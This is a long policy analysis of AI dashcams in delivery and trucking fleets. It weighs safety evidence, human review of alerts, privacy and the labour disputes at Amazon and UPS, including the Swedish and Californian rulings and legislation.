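Privacy is a more serious objection to review, because someone has to watch footage of the driver to check a flagged violation. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, surveyed drivers about driver-facing cameras. Women rated the cameras' protection of their privacy 24% lower than men did, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Some described voyeurism, comments on their appearance and sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed the footage.

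Geotab's *AI Dashcams Empower Fleet Drivers*, a sponsored article by a camera vendor, offers a way around this, in which the camera warns the driver and no manager sees the footage. This supports private warnings much better than it supports automatic penalties, because a driver who loses money over an alert and wants to contest it needs someone to watch the clip.

Supporters can also argue that most consequences are small and easy to undo. Amazon says alerts never change base pay. Howard thinks game-like scoring can reward drivers who enjoy coaching themselves and competing for a higher score. This would be less fun if every score change had to wait for a manager. However, bonuses often depend on a cutoff, so a single alert may cost a driver nothing or the whole week's bonus. A penalty can also be undone only if appeals work, and the drivers who spoke to Vice said that appeals mostly did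 not.

### What business groups said about SB 947

Employers made their fullest case against mandatory review when California debated SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. An April analysis by a California Senate labour committee details the arguments of the Chamber of Commerce coalition. At that stage, the bill required an employer to investigate independently whenever software "assists" with a disciplinary decision. The coalition complained that this applied equally whether the software informed 1% of the decision or 99%. SB 7, its vetoed predecessor, had required other evidence only when an employer "primarily relied on" the software.

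The coalition also objected that employers would have to send a notice after every such decision and produce the evidence behind it, which could expose confidential interviews with coworkers or advice from lawyers.

The California Trucking Association, Uber and Lyft opposed the bill. The ride-hailing companies argued that it would put riders and drivers at risk and weaken protection against fraud. They objected that it would bar them from relying mainly on customer ratings, even when reports of serious safety incidents accompanied a low rating. They also said that Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on app-based work, already lets their drivers appeal when a company closes their account.

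A company can quickly stop someone from working without penalizing them, which addresses the reasonable worry about danger. In its letter requesting a veto of SB 7, published by the California Hospital Association, the coalition gave the example of an IT contractor whom software catches interfering with customers' accounts. It said a small company would have to give notice, investigate and hand over data before ending the contract. But the company could cut off the contractor's access that afternoon and investigate afterwards. A fleet could likewise take a drowsy driver off the road, on full pay, while someone watched the clip.

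CalChamber (2025) estimated that SB 7 would cost between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year, mostly for extra human resources staff. The estimate, from an analysis for a foundation affiliated with the Chamber, is based on the assumption that 2% of workers would ask to review the data their employer held on them. It is a poor guide to the cost of confirming camera alerts, because collecting a worker's full data file takes far longer than watching a ten-second clip.

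Legislators accepted some of these points. By June, the bill required an investigation only when an employer "primarily relies" on the software's output, and it no longer included the restriction on customer ratings (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, welcomed the later removal of workers' right to sue. The group still opposed the bill because it overlapped with existing state rules and did not define when reliance becomes "primary".

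That vagueness would be a problem for a DSP. A manager might look at a driver's score, talk to the driver for five minutes and then cancel a shift, and it wouldn't be clear whether the score was the main reason. The complaint about software that informs 1% of a decision applies much less to cameras, since a tailgating alert is often the only evidence that a driver did anything wrong.

SHRM, an association of human resources managers, opposed the bill as too broad and prescriptive but said it supported appropriate human involvement in workplace decisions. The coalition had a good case against imposing the same duties on every workplace tool, but much less of one against having someone watch a clip before a driver loses pay.

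### Amazon's crash figures and Samsara's

All of this matters more if the cameras prevent crashes, as Amazon says they do. In 2021, when more than half of its US fleet had the technology, the company told the Washington Examiner that accidents had fallen by 48%. It also reported falls of 77% in stop sign and signal violations, 75% in distracted driving, 60% in driving without a seat belt, and 50% in following-distance violations.

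By 2023 Amazon was giving a lower figure. It told Fortune, as Royle reported, that its collision rate had dropped 35% since it began using the cameras. Amazon repeated that figure in a post on its safety spending, which dated the start of the rollout to 2020. But in an undated update on its DSP programme, Amazon again claimed a 48% reduction across its US network since 2020. The figures might cover different dates or count different kinds of accident, but Amazon doesn't explain the difference in these statements.

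None of these claims rests on a comparison between vans with cameras and vans without them. Amazon could have made that comparison in 2021, when much of the fleet did not yet have cameras. The claims also omit the baseline, so a reader can't tell how many accidents there were before the cameras, over what period, or whether Amazon counted them per mile or per van. The baseline matters especially because the rollout began in 2020, when the pandemic changed both traffic and the number of parcels. Amazon has not published the underlying data with these claims, so outsiders cannot check them.

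Amazon was also changing its driver training and routing. It says that it trained more than 16,000 DSP drivers at 19 driving academies in the last quarter of 2024, and that speeding violations fell by 44.6% in the regions where the academies opened. In September 2025, Amazon described new software that designs safer routes. Chain Store Age reported the company's claim of 31% fewer serious collisions over the previous year. Better training or routes with fewer awkward left turns could account for some of that drop.

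The violation figures have another weakness. They presumably count the cameras' own alerts, and drivers learn what sets a camera off. The vendor in the trial by Bell and colleagues normally adjusted its cameras' sensitivity over time for this reason. A driver might trigger fewer recordings by braking more gently, but still use a phone as much as before.

Samsara's figures at least include a comparison. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that the vendor analysed 2,600 fleets. Fleets with at least 175 vehicles that used Samsara's full package of cameras, in-cab warnings and coaching cut their crash rate by 73% over 30 months, compared with 37% for all fleets of that size. But the fleets chose which package to buy, and those that bought the full one probably cared more about safety to begin with.

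Another of Samsara's results suggests the same thing. Samsara compared its larger customers' federal safety scores before and after they adopted its products. Scores improved by 43% for unsafe driving and by 83% for drugs and alcohol. A dash camera has no obvious way to improve drug and alcohol compliance by that much, so these fleets were probably tightening their management in other ways too.

### Trials of warnings and coaching

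The trial by Bell and colleagues is much better evidence because it had a control group. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government agency, led the trial, which ran from April 2012 to July 2014 at 20 sites belonging to two companies. The companies fitted cameras to 315 vehicles. About half were box trucks delivering to convenience stores, which is fairly close to parcel delivery, and the rest were pickups serving oil and gas operations.

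After a baseline period, drivers at some sites got a light in the cab that flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Drivers at other sites got the light and private coaching, in which a supervisor went through their riskiest clips with them. These two groups then swapped treatments, while a control group got neither. In a final period, the lights and coaching stopped everywhere. Throughout the study, every site displayed a weekly chart of its overall driving, so even the control drivers received some feedback.

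The vendor's trained staff coded one randomly selected clip per vehicle per day, which produced 59,718 usable clips. They looked for about 60 behaviours and scored each clip for severity. The table gives the share of clips that showed serious risky driving, such as texting, and the share that showed someone without a seat belt.

| Group and period | Serious risky driving | No seat belt |
|---|---|---|
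| Feedback sites, baseline | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Feedback sites, light only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Feedback sites, light and coaching | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Feedback sites, after feedback ended | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Control sites, baseline | 12.6% | 31.2% |
| Control sites, while other sites had feedback | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Control sites, final period | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Serious risky driving fell by 43% from baseline when drivers had both the light and coaching. But the control sites improved by 22% over the same periods, so a good part of the fall might have happened without them.

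Using a statistical model, the researchers still found a clear benefit from coaching. With the light and coaching together, the odds that a clip showed serious risky driving were 48% lower than the control group's trend would predict (95% confidence interval 18% to 67%). For the light alone, the estimated reduction was 14%, but the interval ran from a 49% reduction to a 43% increase, so it is unclear from the trial whether the light helped.

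Today's in-cab warnings may still be useful. The light made no sound and responded only to manoeuvres such as hard braking and swerving, so it could stay green while a driver texted on a smooth, straight road. A modern camera can detect the phone and trigger an audible warning to put it down.

Fatigue warnings seem to work well. At an Australian freight company, a sound and a vibrating seat reduced fatigue events by about 66% per hour driven, compared with an earlier period when the system recorded events without warning drivers. The reduction reached about 94% when the company was also notified of each event and could speak to the driver. A trained person checked a three-second video in real time before each notification, so confirmation can be fast enough even for an emergency. However, the study had no separate control group, and the company already had a strong safety programme.

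Automated feedback after the trip may help too. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports two field tests, in Britain and Nigeria, of software that writes driving advice. In one, with 54 drivers, the rate of unsafe events fell by 19.4% once the advice began, and 43 of them improved. That test had no parallel control group, and the control sites in the American trial improved by about as much without personal feedback.

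None of these studies shows a reduction in crashes. In the American trial, the vendor, concerned about liability, did not score collisions. NIOSH later listed as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often. Rick Reinoehl of the insurance broker Marsh Risk told Transport Topics that the evidence that in-cab warnings and driver-assistance systems reduce collisions is clearer than the evidence that coaching prevents rare, catastrophic ones.

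### Whether penalties add anything

The effect of coaching is also hard to separate from the fear of a penalty, because Bell and colleagues did not know how the two companies rewarded good driving or punished bad driving. Drivers may have improved because they learned from the clips, or because they worried about what the supervisor might do next time. The trial tested coaching only in combination with the light, so it doesn't show what coaching would achieve alone.

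Serious risky driving fell further, to 4.8%, in the final period, after the lights and coaching had stopped and supervisors had lost their routine access to the clips. This looks more like a lasting change of habit than a response to immediate consequences. But drivers still had cameras in their cabs, and the benefit for seat belt use was no longer statistically clear.

Bell and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback changed behaviour more when it came with rewards, which suggests that incentives help. Road cameras that catch the general public provide evidence on punishment. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied a Chinese city that had installed cameras at different intersections at different times. Accidents fell and stayed lower near cameras that used machine learning to detect many kinds of violation, compared with intersections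 that had older cameras or none. They attribute part of the effect to deterrence.

This is probably the best available support for automatic consequences, because it measured accidents and involved a system that exists to catch violations. It doesn't show that penalties have to be immediate. Fines from road cameras often arrive by post days or weeks later, and knowing that a fine will come can deter drivers. Losing a company bonus is also a different kind of penalty from a fine, and a driver who thinks the camera is often wrong may see little connection between driving carefully and keeping the bonus.

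Human confirmation would delay only the penalty. The in-cab system can still warn a driver to put down the phone long before anyone sees the clip. Coaching need not slow down either, because a supervisor who goes through a clip with a driver has to watch it anyway and can drop the matter if the alert is false.

Even this delay may not matter much, because Amazon rated drivers weekly. A DSP that confirmed Monday's alert by Friday could still apply the penalty at the usual time.

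Missed penalties are a larger risk than delayed ones, and supporters of automatic consequences should emphasize them more. Reviewers might run out of time or dismiss correct alerts, and drivers might then learn that they can often get away with rolling through a stop sign. If deterrence depends on near-certain punishment, careless or overloaded reviewers could weaken it.

### A trial that could separate the three

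A trial would have to vary the warnings, coaching and penalties separately. Every van would carry the same camera, and the researchers would assign whole depots to treatments at random, because drivers at the same depot share vans and talk to each other. Some depots would have cameras that recorded silently, some would have voice warnings alone, and some would have warnings and coaching that stayed off the driver's record. The rest would have warnings, coaching and penalties. Half of these would apply penalties automatically, and half only after a person confirmed the alert.

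If drivers improved as soon as the voice alert came on, and coaching and penalties added little, there would be no safety reason to skip confirmation. If crashes were clearly rarer at depots with automatic penalties than at depots where a person confirms violations first, supporters of automatic consequences would have the evidence they now lack. To find out whether penalties work without coaching, the researchers would also need a group of depots with penalties but no coaching.

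Researchers comparing treatments across depots could not measure the results by counting alerts, since the treatments might lead drivers to avoid triggering the camera. They would need crash records and, as in the NIOSH-led trial, randomly chosen clips with a fixed sensitivity setting. The people coding those clips should not know which treatment each depot had.

The main difficulty is that crashes are rare. Suppose each van has one crash every five years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, a simple comparison would need about 350 crashes in the control group, or roughly 1,800 vans followed for a year. The difference between automatic and confirmed penalties is likely to be much smaller. Detecting a 5% difference would take about 6,100 crashes, or some 30,000 vans followed for a year, in each group, and randomly assigning whole depots instead of individual vans would raise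 these numbers. Only a company on Amazon's scale could run a trial that large, though a smaller one could still measure risky driving.

A fleet that didn't want to randomise could introduce penalties at some depots before others and compare the changes in their crash rates. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) uses this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, to study the cameras that fine speeding drivers in New York.

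ATRI began a study of driver-facing cameras in 2026. Its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks carriers for data from a year before they installed the cameras and a year after, and ATRI planned a separate survey of carriers without them. According to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras*, ATRI will also examine how carriers manage the data and whether this relates to their safety. The study may give a better idea of whether cameras reduce crashes, but the effect of penalties will be hard to isolate because the carriers volunteer and choose their own policies.

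## The case for keeping alerts out of discipline, and the labour disputes behind it

If drivers become safer mainly because of warnings and coaching, a fleet could give up penalties with little loss of safety. Some drivers and unions want this anyway, for reasons that have little to do with crash figures. They accept a camera that alerts a driver to put down a phone, but they think the employer should not be able to use the record to punish the driver, even if a manager has watched the clip and the violation is real.

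Under the strict version of this position, alerts stay in the cab and the employer never learns of them. Under a looser version, a trainer may see the alerts and talk to the driver, but no one may use them to cut a bonus or issue a written warning.

### Objections to accurate monitoring

Jonathan Rosenblum's warning for a rolling stop shows why human confirmation doesn't satisfy everyone. The alert was correct, and the supervisor who issued the warning had the video. Rosenblum still calls the system "pitiless" in Truthout, and asks who has never done a rolling stop. A supervisor without cameras might catch a driver doing this once in several years, whereas a camera can report it nearly every time. Drivers may accept a strict rule when enforcement is rare but find it harsh when enforcement is constant, and a reviewer can't fix that because the violations are real.

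Monitoring can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. *Digitala drivkrafter*, a report by the Swedish union Transport on technology in its members' jobs, summarises 2020 research by Ravid and colleagues. They found that when employers monitor individual performance and use the results for discipline, workers enjoy their jobs less, feel less committed and think worse of management, and they linked this kind of monitoring to stress and burnout. Reactions depended heavily on the person and the setting, and the union says feedback on one's work can be welcome. The research therefore supports separating alerts from discipline more than it supports removing the cameras.

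Human confirmation might even make the monitoring harder to challenge. Rosenblum regards human corroboration under California's SB 947 as a workaround, because a supervisor only has to agree with the camera. A supervisor who approves nearly every clip gives drivers little protection, but the company can then say that a person made each decision.

Supporters of confirmation could fairly reply that this is an argument for more careful reviewers, but even a careful reviewer needs footage, so the company has to store it and let someone watch it. That brings back the risk of the harassment by reviewers that some women reported in ATRI's survey, whereas an alert that only the driver hears doesn't require anyone to watch footage.

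Employers can also use stored records for a purpose that nobody mentioned at the start. Guidance from IMY, the Swedish privacy authority, gives the example of an electronic vehicle log kept to satisfy the tax office. If an employer introduced the log only for that purpose, it may not use it to check how well employees perform. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group inside the American union, says something similar happened at UPS. According to its petition against the cameras, *UPS Installing Cameras Inside Package Cars*, UPS first presented telematics (GPS and vehicle sensors) as a safety tool and then used it to harass and discipline drivers.

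### The duty to act on dangerous driving

Suppose a driver texts at 50 mph most afternoons and ignores the in-cab voice alerts. If alerts never leave the cab, the employer may learn of the habit only after a crash. If they go only to a trainer who cannot discipline anyone, the trainer might speak to the driver four times and then have no further options. The employer would find either outcome hard to explain to the family of someone the driver killed.

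A policy of keeping alerts out of discipline would be hard to explain to a jury. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024), which presents ATRI's survey of drivers, legal experts and insurers, reports that drivers dislike punitive use of the cameras but legal experts believe it is necessary. After a crash, the injured person's lawyers may argue that the company failed to supervise the driver. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, they can obtain driver-facing footage during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, and use it to show a long history of bad driving.

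Coaching can help a company answer that charge, but only if it works. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* reports that the legal experts thought poor coaching could be worse than none. If a company repeatedly coaches a driver about a habit that later contributes to a crash, the jury may see the coaching records as proof of an ineffective safety programme. This is a serious problem for a fleet that sends alerts to a trainer but rules out any further step.

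A fleet that keeps alerts inside the cab avoids building up that history, but a lawyer could still ask why the company chose not to receive them. Leslie advises carriers that don't want driver-facing cameras to avoid in-cab systems that contain an inactive one, presumably because a lawyer could ask a similar question about a camera the company had but left off.

The safety evidence also counts against keeping alerts entirely private. The Australian fatigue warnings worked better when the company was also told about each event, and the NIOSH-led trial found a clear benefit only when supervisors coached drivers. Neither study shows that the company needed the power to punish, so a rule that lets it see alerts but not discipline drivers over them could keep most of the known benefit.

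Supporters of a no-discipline rule can also point out that the employer can still act on a police ticket, a crash investigation, or a supervisor's own observation of a driver texting. But it can't discipline a driver for a dangerous habit that only the camera has recorded. That seems tolerable for most rolled stop signs but much harder to accept when a driver keeps texting after several warnings, so a workable rule would probably need an exception.

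### The UPS cameras in Sweden

The Swedish dispute over the Lytx cameras at UPS is mainly about who gets the alerts. According to Arbetet, the cameras log how long drivers look away from the road and whether they eat or drink in the van. A voice rebukes drivers when the software detects something unusual. The information then goes to the manager. UPS says the cameras are for road safety.

"Marie", the anonymous driver Arbetet interviewed, said UPS brought in the cameras without discussing them with employees, and that the result was more stress and more accidents. She said the camera "starts screaming" when she is too close to the car ahead and when she looks right and left at an intersection. The article gives no accident figures to test her claim about accidents and includes no reply from UPS, which the newspaper had contacted.

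Transport tried to stop the cameras through central negotiations with UPS. Swedish employers with a collective agreement generally have to negotiate with the union before an important change, and *Digitala drivkrafter* says that new technology often counts as one. The employer must wait for the talks to finish but does not need the union's consent. Gustaf Järsberg, the Transport official who described the talks to Arbetet, said UPS thought the union's questions were too awkward and walked out. UPS then installed the cameras. Järsberg has given the only public account of why the talks failed.

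Järsberg says giving the employer this data leads to management by the minute. His objection would still apply if UPS hired people to check every alert before adding points to a driver's total. The union would presumably have much less to object to if the voice only warned the driver.

About 50 drivers then complained to IMY and asked it to examine whether the cameras were legal. According to *Digitala drivkrafter*, the complaint came from drivers instead of their union because only individuals can start such a case under the Swedish rules. The union wants to be able to complain itself, because employees who put their names on a complaint are left exposed to their employer. Marie stayed anonymous in the newspaper because she feared for her job.

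IMY does not appear to have announced a decision on the UPS complaint as of early December 2026, but in June it ruled on similar cameras at the security company Securitas. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2026), Securitas tested cameras in 53 patrol cars in December 2024 and in 42 cars the following spring. The software checked for phone use, inattention, missing seat belts, covered cameras and, for a time, smoking. It first showed the driver a warning icon. If the driver did not correct the behaviour within 10 to 20 seconds, it showed another warning and registered the event.

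Securitas argued that it needed the cameras to prevent injuries and investigate accidents, and that it had tried information campaigns and other sensors without enough success. IMY accepted that these interests were legitimate and found some support for the claim that the cameras were necessary. But it ruled that the company's interests did not outweigh employees' right not to be filmed continuously at work, and reprimanded the company. One factor was that the system sent some warnings to the employer as well as the driver.

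The cameras recorded continuously only in December 2024. In the spring they detected and registered events without recording continuously, and IMY found no legal basis for that either. IMY did not examine how often the alerts were wrong, so having a person check each one would probably not have made the pilot lawful. It also did not decide whether a camera that warned only the driver would be lawful.

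The ruling is a bad sign for UPS but does not settle its case. UPS may have stronger safety arguments, since its drivers spend most of the day on the road. But IMY reprimanded Securitas rather than fining it partly because the company had run a small pilot and ended it. IMY said that systematic unlawful monitoring of employees should normally lead to a substantial fine.

### The American UPS agreement

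In the United States, UPS drivers won limits on the same vendor's cameras through collective bargaining. UPS first tested the technology at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma and said it would make drivers and the public safer, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*. On July 28, 2022, drivers at a depot in Brooklyn rallied under the slogan "Safety Not Surveillance". Jacobin's *UPS Is Installing Surveillance Cameras in Our Trucks, but Not Air Conditioning* (2022) describes their anger that the company was spending money on cameras while they worked in dangerous heat.

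The two sides agreed on new rules a year later. Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), which runs until July 2028, bars UPS from disciplining an employee "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics" or similar tracking systems. The previous version protected only drivers, and only from discharge. The rule has an exception for dishonesty, which the agreement defines as an intentional attempt to defraud the company. A driver who misremembers what the technology recorded does not count as dishonest.

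The agreement is stricter about cameras. It bans inward-facing cameras and says the "capability" of road-facing ones shall "not be used for discipline". UPS may install driver-facing "sensors" that sound an alert in the cab when they detect distraction, and may use them to coach people in its training programme, Integrad, or in their first 30 days of qualifying as a driver.

| Source of the information | What UPS may do with it |
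|---|---|
| GPS and telematics | Discipline, if there is also other evidence or the employee was dishonest |
| Road-facing camera | No discipline |
| Driver-facing sensor | Sound an alert in the cab; coach trainees and drivers on probation; no discipline |

UPS could not use a camera clip to issue a warning to a driver who rolled through a stop sign as Rosenblum did, though a supervisor who saw it in person could still report it.

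The rule for GPS and telematics is closer to human confirmation, but stricter. UPS must confirm any violation serious enough for discharge, other than dishonesty, "by direct observation or other corroborating evidence". A manager who reads the GPS record and agrees with it has not added any evidence. Under a similar rule for Amazon vans, watching the clip would not be enough to confirm a violation.

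The agreement is less clear about warnings. In its summary for members, Teamsters (2023) says the new language prevents "any discipline based solely on technology". But another paragraph of the agreement bars a warning notice based solely on GPS or telematics unless the employee has first had verbal counselling about an identical infraction. This seems to allow such a notice for a second seat belt violation, though the broader rule would forbid it. The conflict probably arose because the negotiators extended the broader rule from discharge to all discipline but left the paragraph on warnings almost unchanged.

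### Complaints about the UPS agreement

Some UPS managers appear to be ignoring the limits on driver-facing sensors. *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), says members in some areas report that managers have called them into the office and questioned them about in-cab alerts. These drivers had seniority, and UPS may not even coach such drivers on the basis of the sensors. TDU tells members to see their steward and file a grievance, but doesn't say how many drivers have complained or whether any has won.

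It is unclear how the managers knew about the alerts. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025), UPS had told Teamsters Local 776, a branch of the union, that as of September 2023 the inside sensor would alert only the driver, and that UPS had disabled the associated data in the vendor's online portal. The site is openly hostile to the Teamsters' leadership. Either some data still reaches managers or they learned of the alerts another way, such as by riding along. The site also mentions social media claims that managers have watched footage from inside the cab, but says it has not verified them. According to Teamsters for a Democratic Union, Lytx has confirmed that the devices in the vans record neither audio nor video.

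A driver named Wayne Adkins has disputed the agreement's distinction between a camera and a sensor. He took several Lytx devices apart for a grievance and found that the driver-facing and road-facing parts used the same common type of image sensor. He also found that the vendor's patents and documents repeatedly called the driver-facing part a camera. World Socialist Web Site concludes that UPS is breaking the ban on inward-facing cameras and blames the union for accepting the word "sensor".

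Adkins seems to be right about the hardware, since software can't recognise a phone in someone's hand without an image of it. UPS may still have complied with the agreement, because the same clause permits driver-facing sensors that detect distraction. It is harder to say whether software that examines the images, warns the driver and keeps nothing counts as monitoring. Adkins and the outlet think it does. The union's negotiators accepted such software as long as its results weren't used in discipline.

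Truck drivers in Illinois also sued the vendor Lytx under the state's biometric privacy law, saying that its devices scanned the geometry of their faces. Their complaint did not depend on the software making mistakes. Lytx denied breaking the law and settled with about 3,600 drivers for $4.25 million, or roughly $1,200 each before any legal fees.

Many UPS drivers also have reason to distrust managers as reviewers. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Contract Enforcement* describes a centre manager in Dallas who issued more than 1,000 notices of discipline in a centre with 87 union members, about 12 for each member. A national grievance committee imposed several financial penalties for harassment. The case did not specifically involve cameras, but it helps explain why drivers might prefer keeping alerts from managers to a promise that managers will check them.

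Amazon has accepted a comparable limit in Italy, though not for drivers. Rosenblum writes in Truthout that unions there negotiated an agreement with the company in 2026 that bans disciplining warehouse workers based on camera surveillance. An Amazon delivery colleague in Italy told Rosenblum that vans there have no cameras.

### Evasion, organising and resignations

Drivers who can't get rid of a camera may try to defeat it. The simplest way is to cover the lens, and the people who build and run these systems clearly expect this. The Securitas software registered a covered camera as an event, and Rosenblum's account includes a warning that Amazon counts every time a working camera is off. Dark sunglasses would be a subtler method, since software that tracks a driver's gaze needs to see the eyes. There are no good figures on how many drivers do either.

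Penalties give drivers a stronger reason to cover the camera, because an alert can then cost them the week's bonus instead of just annoying them with a beep. Covering the lens also removes the warning that might have prevented a crash, so a fleet that punishes every alert could lose some of the camera's safety benefit. The employer can penalise drivers for covering the lens, as Amazon apparently does, but it is then disciplining them over the camera instead of their driving.

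Managers can lose faith in alerts too. The Amazon contractor in Washington who told Vice that contesting events was futile had more or less given up on correcting them. A manager who has opened enough clips of drivers checking their mirrors may stop opening them and miss one that shows a driver asleep. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Leslie recommends that fleets not classify false triggers as events or coach drivers over them. Leslie also says that drivers and legal experts both favour less sensitive settings, which would mean fewer annoying alerts for drivers and less false "evidence" that a plaintiff could use.

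Opposition to cameras has helped unions organise. UPS drivers rallied, signed petitions and won contract language, and their Swedish colleagues filed a joint complaint. The Teamsters are now campaigning in New York City for the Delivery Protection Act, which would require Amazon to hire drivers directly. Truthout presents the bill partly as a way for drivers to unionise and resist surveillance. But drivers in these campaigns also complained about heat, workload or their employment status, so it is hard to say how much the cameras contributed.

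Even less is known about resignations. Transport Topics' *Fleet Executives Split on Inward-Facing Cameras* covers three trucking safety executives who spoke at a conference in April 2023. Two had kept inward-facing cameras despite drivers' initial discontent, and one had dropped them. Benton Elliott, a vice president of safety, said inward and outward cameras, collision mitigation systems and simulators were "probably the best things that we've implemented". Leslie suggests that carriers without driver-facing cameras cite the difficulty of recruiting and keeping safe drivers. None of this shows how many drivers quit. A fleet could find out by comparing the change in resignations after installation with the change over the same period at depots that did not yet have cameras.

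### Dislike of being watched

ATRI's 2023 survey is the best-known measure of what drivers think of in-cab cameras. About 650 users of driver-facing cameras gave them an average of 2.24 out of 10, according to FleetOwner. Drivers who used road-facing cameras gave those 8.19, Transport Topics reported.

False alerts are unlikely to explain most of that gap. Road-facing cameras can produce them too, including the tailgating alerts that Amazon drivers complained about, though many of the road-facing cameras in the survey may only have recorded video. Legal experts told ATRI that road-facing footage helped exonerate the driver after a crash 63% of the time, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. They and the insurance experts put the figure for driver-facing footage at about half, too small a difference to explain such different ratings. It seems that many drivers simply do not want a camera pointed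 at them.

Some drivers fear accurate footage. One described a crash in which another vehicle runs a red light and hits the truck. The road-facing camera proves that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the driver taking a drink at the moment of impact. The driver told ATRI that such footage only provides "ammo" for lawyers or the company. A reviewer would confirm that the driver was taking a drink, which would leave the driver worse off.

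Drivers' approval of cameras depends partly on how the company uses them. Approval was 22% higher for cameras that save footage only around an event than for those that record continuously, according to Leslie. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that it was 87% higher at carriers that used the video for a combination of safety programmes, coaching and training than at those with no such proactive use. However, an 87% increase on a rating of 2 out of 10 still gives less than 4. Carriers that coach their drivers may also treat them better in other ways. When ATRI asked what would make the cameras more acceptable, drivers suggested ending punitive use, showing footage only after a crash, turning the camera off when the truck is stationary, and raising pay.

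These opinions came from truck drivers in 2023 and may have shifted since. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* mentions anecdotal signs of growing acceptance. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Highlighted Research* lists no results yet from the institute's new study, which focuses on safety outcomes rather than drivers' opinions.

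A Swedish survey found less hostility to monitoring in general. In November 2023 Transport sent questions to a random sample of its members in delivery, taxis, ports, warehouses, security and waste collection, and 2,345 (24%) of the 9,701 people it reached replied. A quarter said monitoring and controls made their work environment worse, 17% said they improved it, and 58% saw no effect. The questions covered GPS, activity logs and ordinary security cameras as well as anything in a vehicle, so the results are weak evidence about cameras that score drivers. Members with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

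One result from Transport bears on who should see the alerts. Among members who said their workplace had rules on who could access monitoring data, 3% found the monitoring seriously intrusive, compared with 22% of those who said there were no such rules. Workplaces with clear rules may be better run, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. The result still fits the union's view that what happens to the data matters more than the technology.

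Marie complains about both errors and surveillance at UPS. When the camera flags her for looking both ways at an intersection, a reviewer could see why she turned her head and keep the points off her total. *Digitala drivkrafter* cites a similar case from research on buses, where a system counted sudden braking as bad driving even when the driver braked to avoid an accident. A reviewer with video of the road could correct that too.

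But the reviewer would see the alert only after the voice had startled Marie in the middle of the intersection. Preventing that would require better software or a higher threshold. She would also feel just as watched as before, or more so, since another person would now be looking at her clips. To learn how much human review could reduce the hostility, a survey would have to ask drivers to rate the same camera under three conditions: as it is, with a person checking every alert before any penalty, and with no alerts reaching the employer.

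## How often camera alerts are wrong

Most public evidence about these cameras concerns how often they detect real violations, so it is hard to know how many of their alerts are false.

### From accuracy to precision

The camera in the invented fleet described earlier was right about nearly 99% of approaches to stop signs, yet about a third of its alerts were false. The same calculation works for any camera and any violation:

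precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of monitored moments that produce a true alert, and the bottom is the share that produce any alert. In the invented fleet, true alerts come to 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and false ones to 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. Precision is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%.

Because violations are rare, the formula multiplies recall by a small number and the false positive rate by a number close to one. The table shows the effect for a camera that catches 99% of violations and ignores 99% of moments without one. This camera is 99% accurate however common violations are.

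| Base rate | Precision | False alerts in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 88% | 12 |
| 2% | 67% | 33 |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91 |

Only the 7% figure comes from data. *Monitor seatbelt compliance with AI dashcam video enhancements* (Lori, 2026) reports that Verizon Connect, another camera vendor, analysed 70 million driver-facing videos and found that about 7% of commercial drivers do not fasten their seat belts. A camera's seat belt alerts could be fairly reliable even if most of its alerts for something much rarer, such as a driver falling asleep, are wrong.

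Lori also reports that seat belt events were 60% lower in vehicles with in-cab warnings turned on. If the violations themselves fell that much, from 7% to 2.8%, the precision of this camera's seat belt alerts would drop from 88% to 74%. A fleet that measured precision when it installed the cameras might be relying on an outdated figure a year later.

For the same reason, laboratory tests can make precision look better than it would be on the road. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained video-language models, which answer questions about video in words, to sort dashcam clips into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. They tested the models on 66 clips of each kind. One model's scores imply that it found 36 of the 66 collisions and wrongly labelled two other clips as collisions, a precision of 95%.

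In the full set of clips, however, normal driving outnumbers collisions by 43 to 1. At the same error rates, precision would be about 67% if both mistaken clips were near-collisions and about 30% if both were normal driving. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate. Real driving would be harder still, because the researchers cut their clips from videos that each contained a collision or a near-collision.

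### Queensland's road cameras

In Queensland, Australia, a government programme uses roadside cameras to photograph passing vehicles, and software scans the photos for drivers holding phones and people without seat belts. Staff at the vendor, Acusensus, check each possible offence, and then the Queensland Revenue Office checks it again before issuing a fine.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
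|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Sent to the vendor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Passed to the Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | about 114,000 | 83% |

The first two figures come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). WhichCar reported the 137,000 reviews, and iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported the fines.

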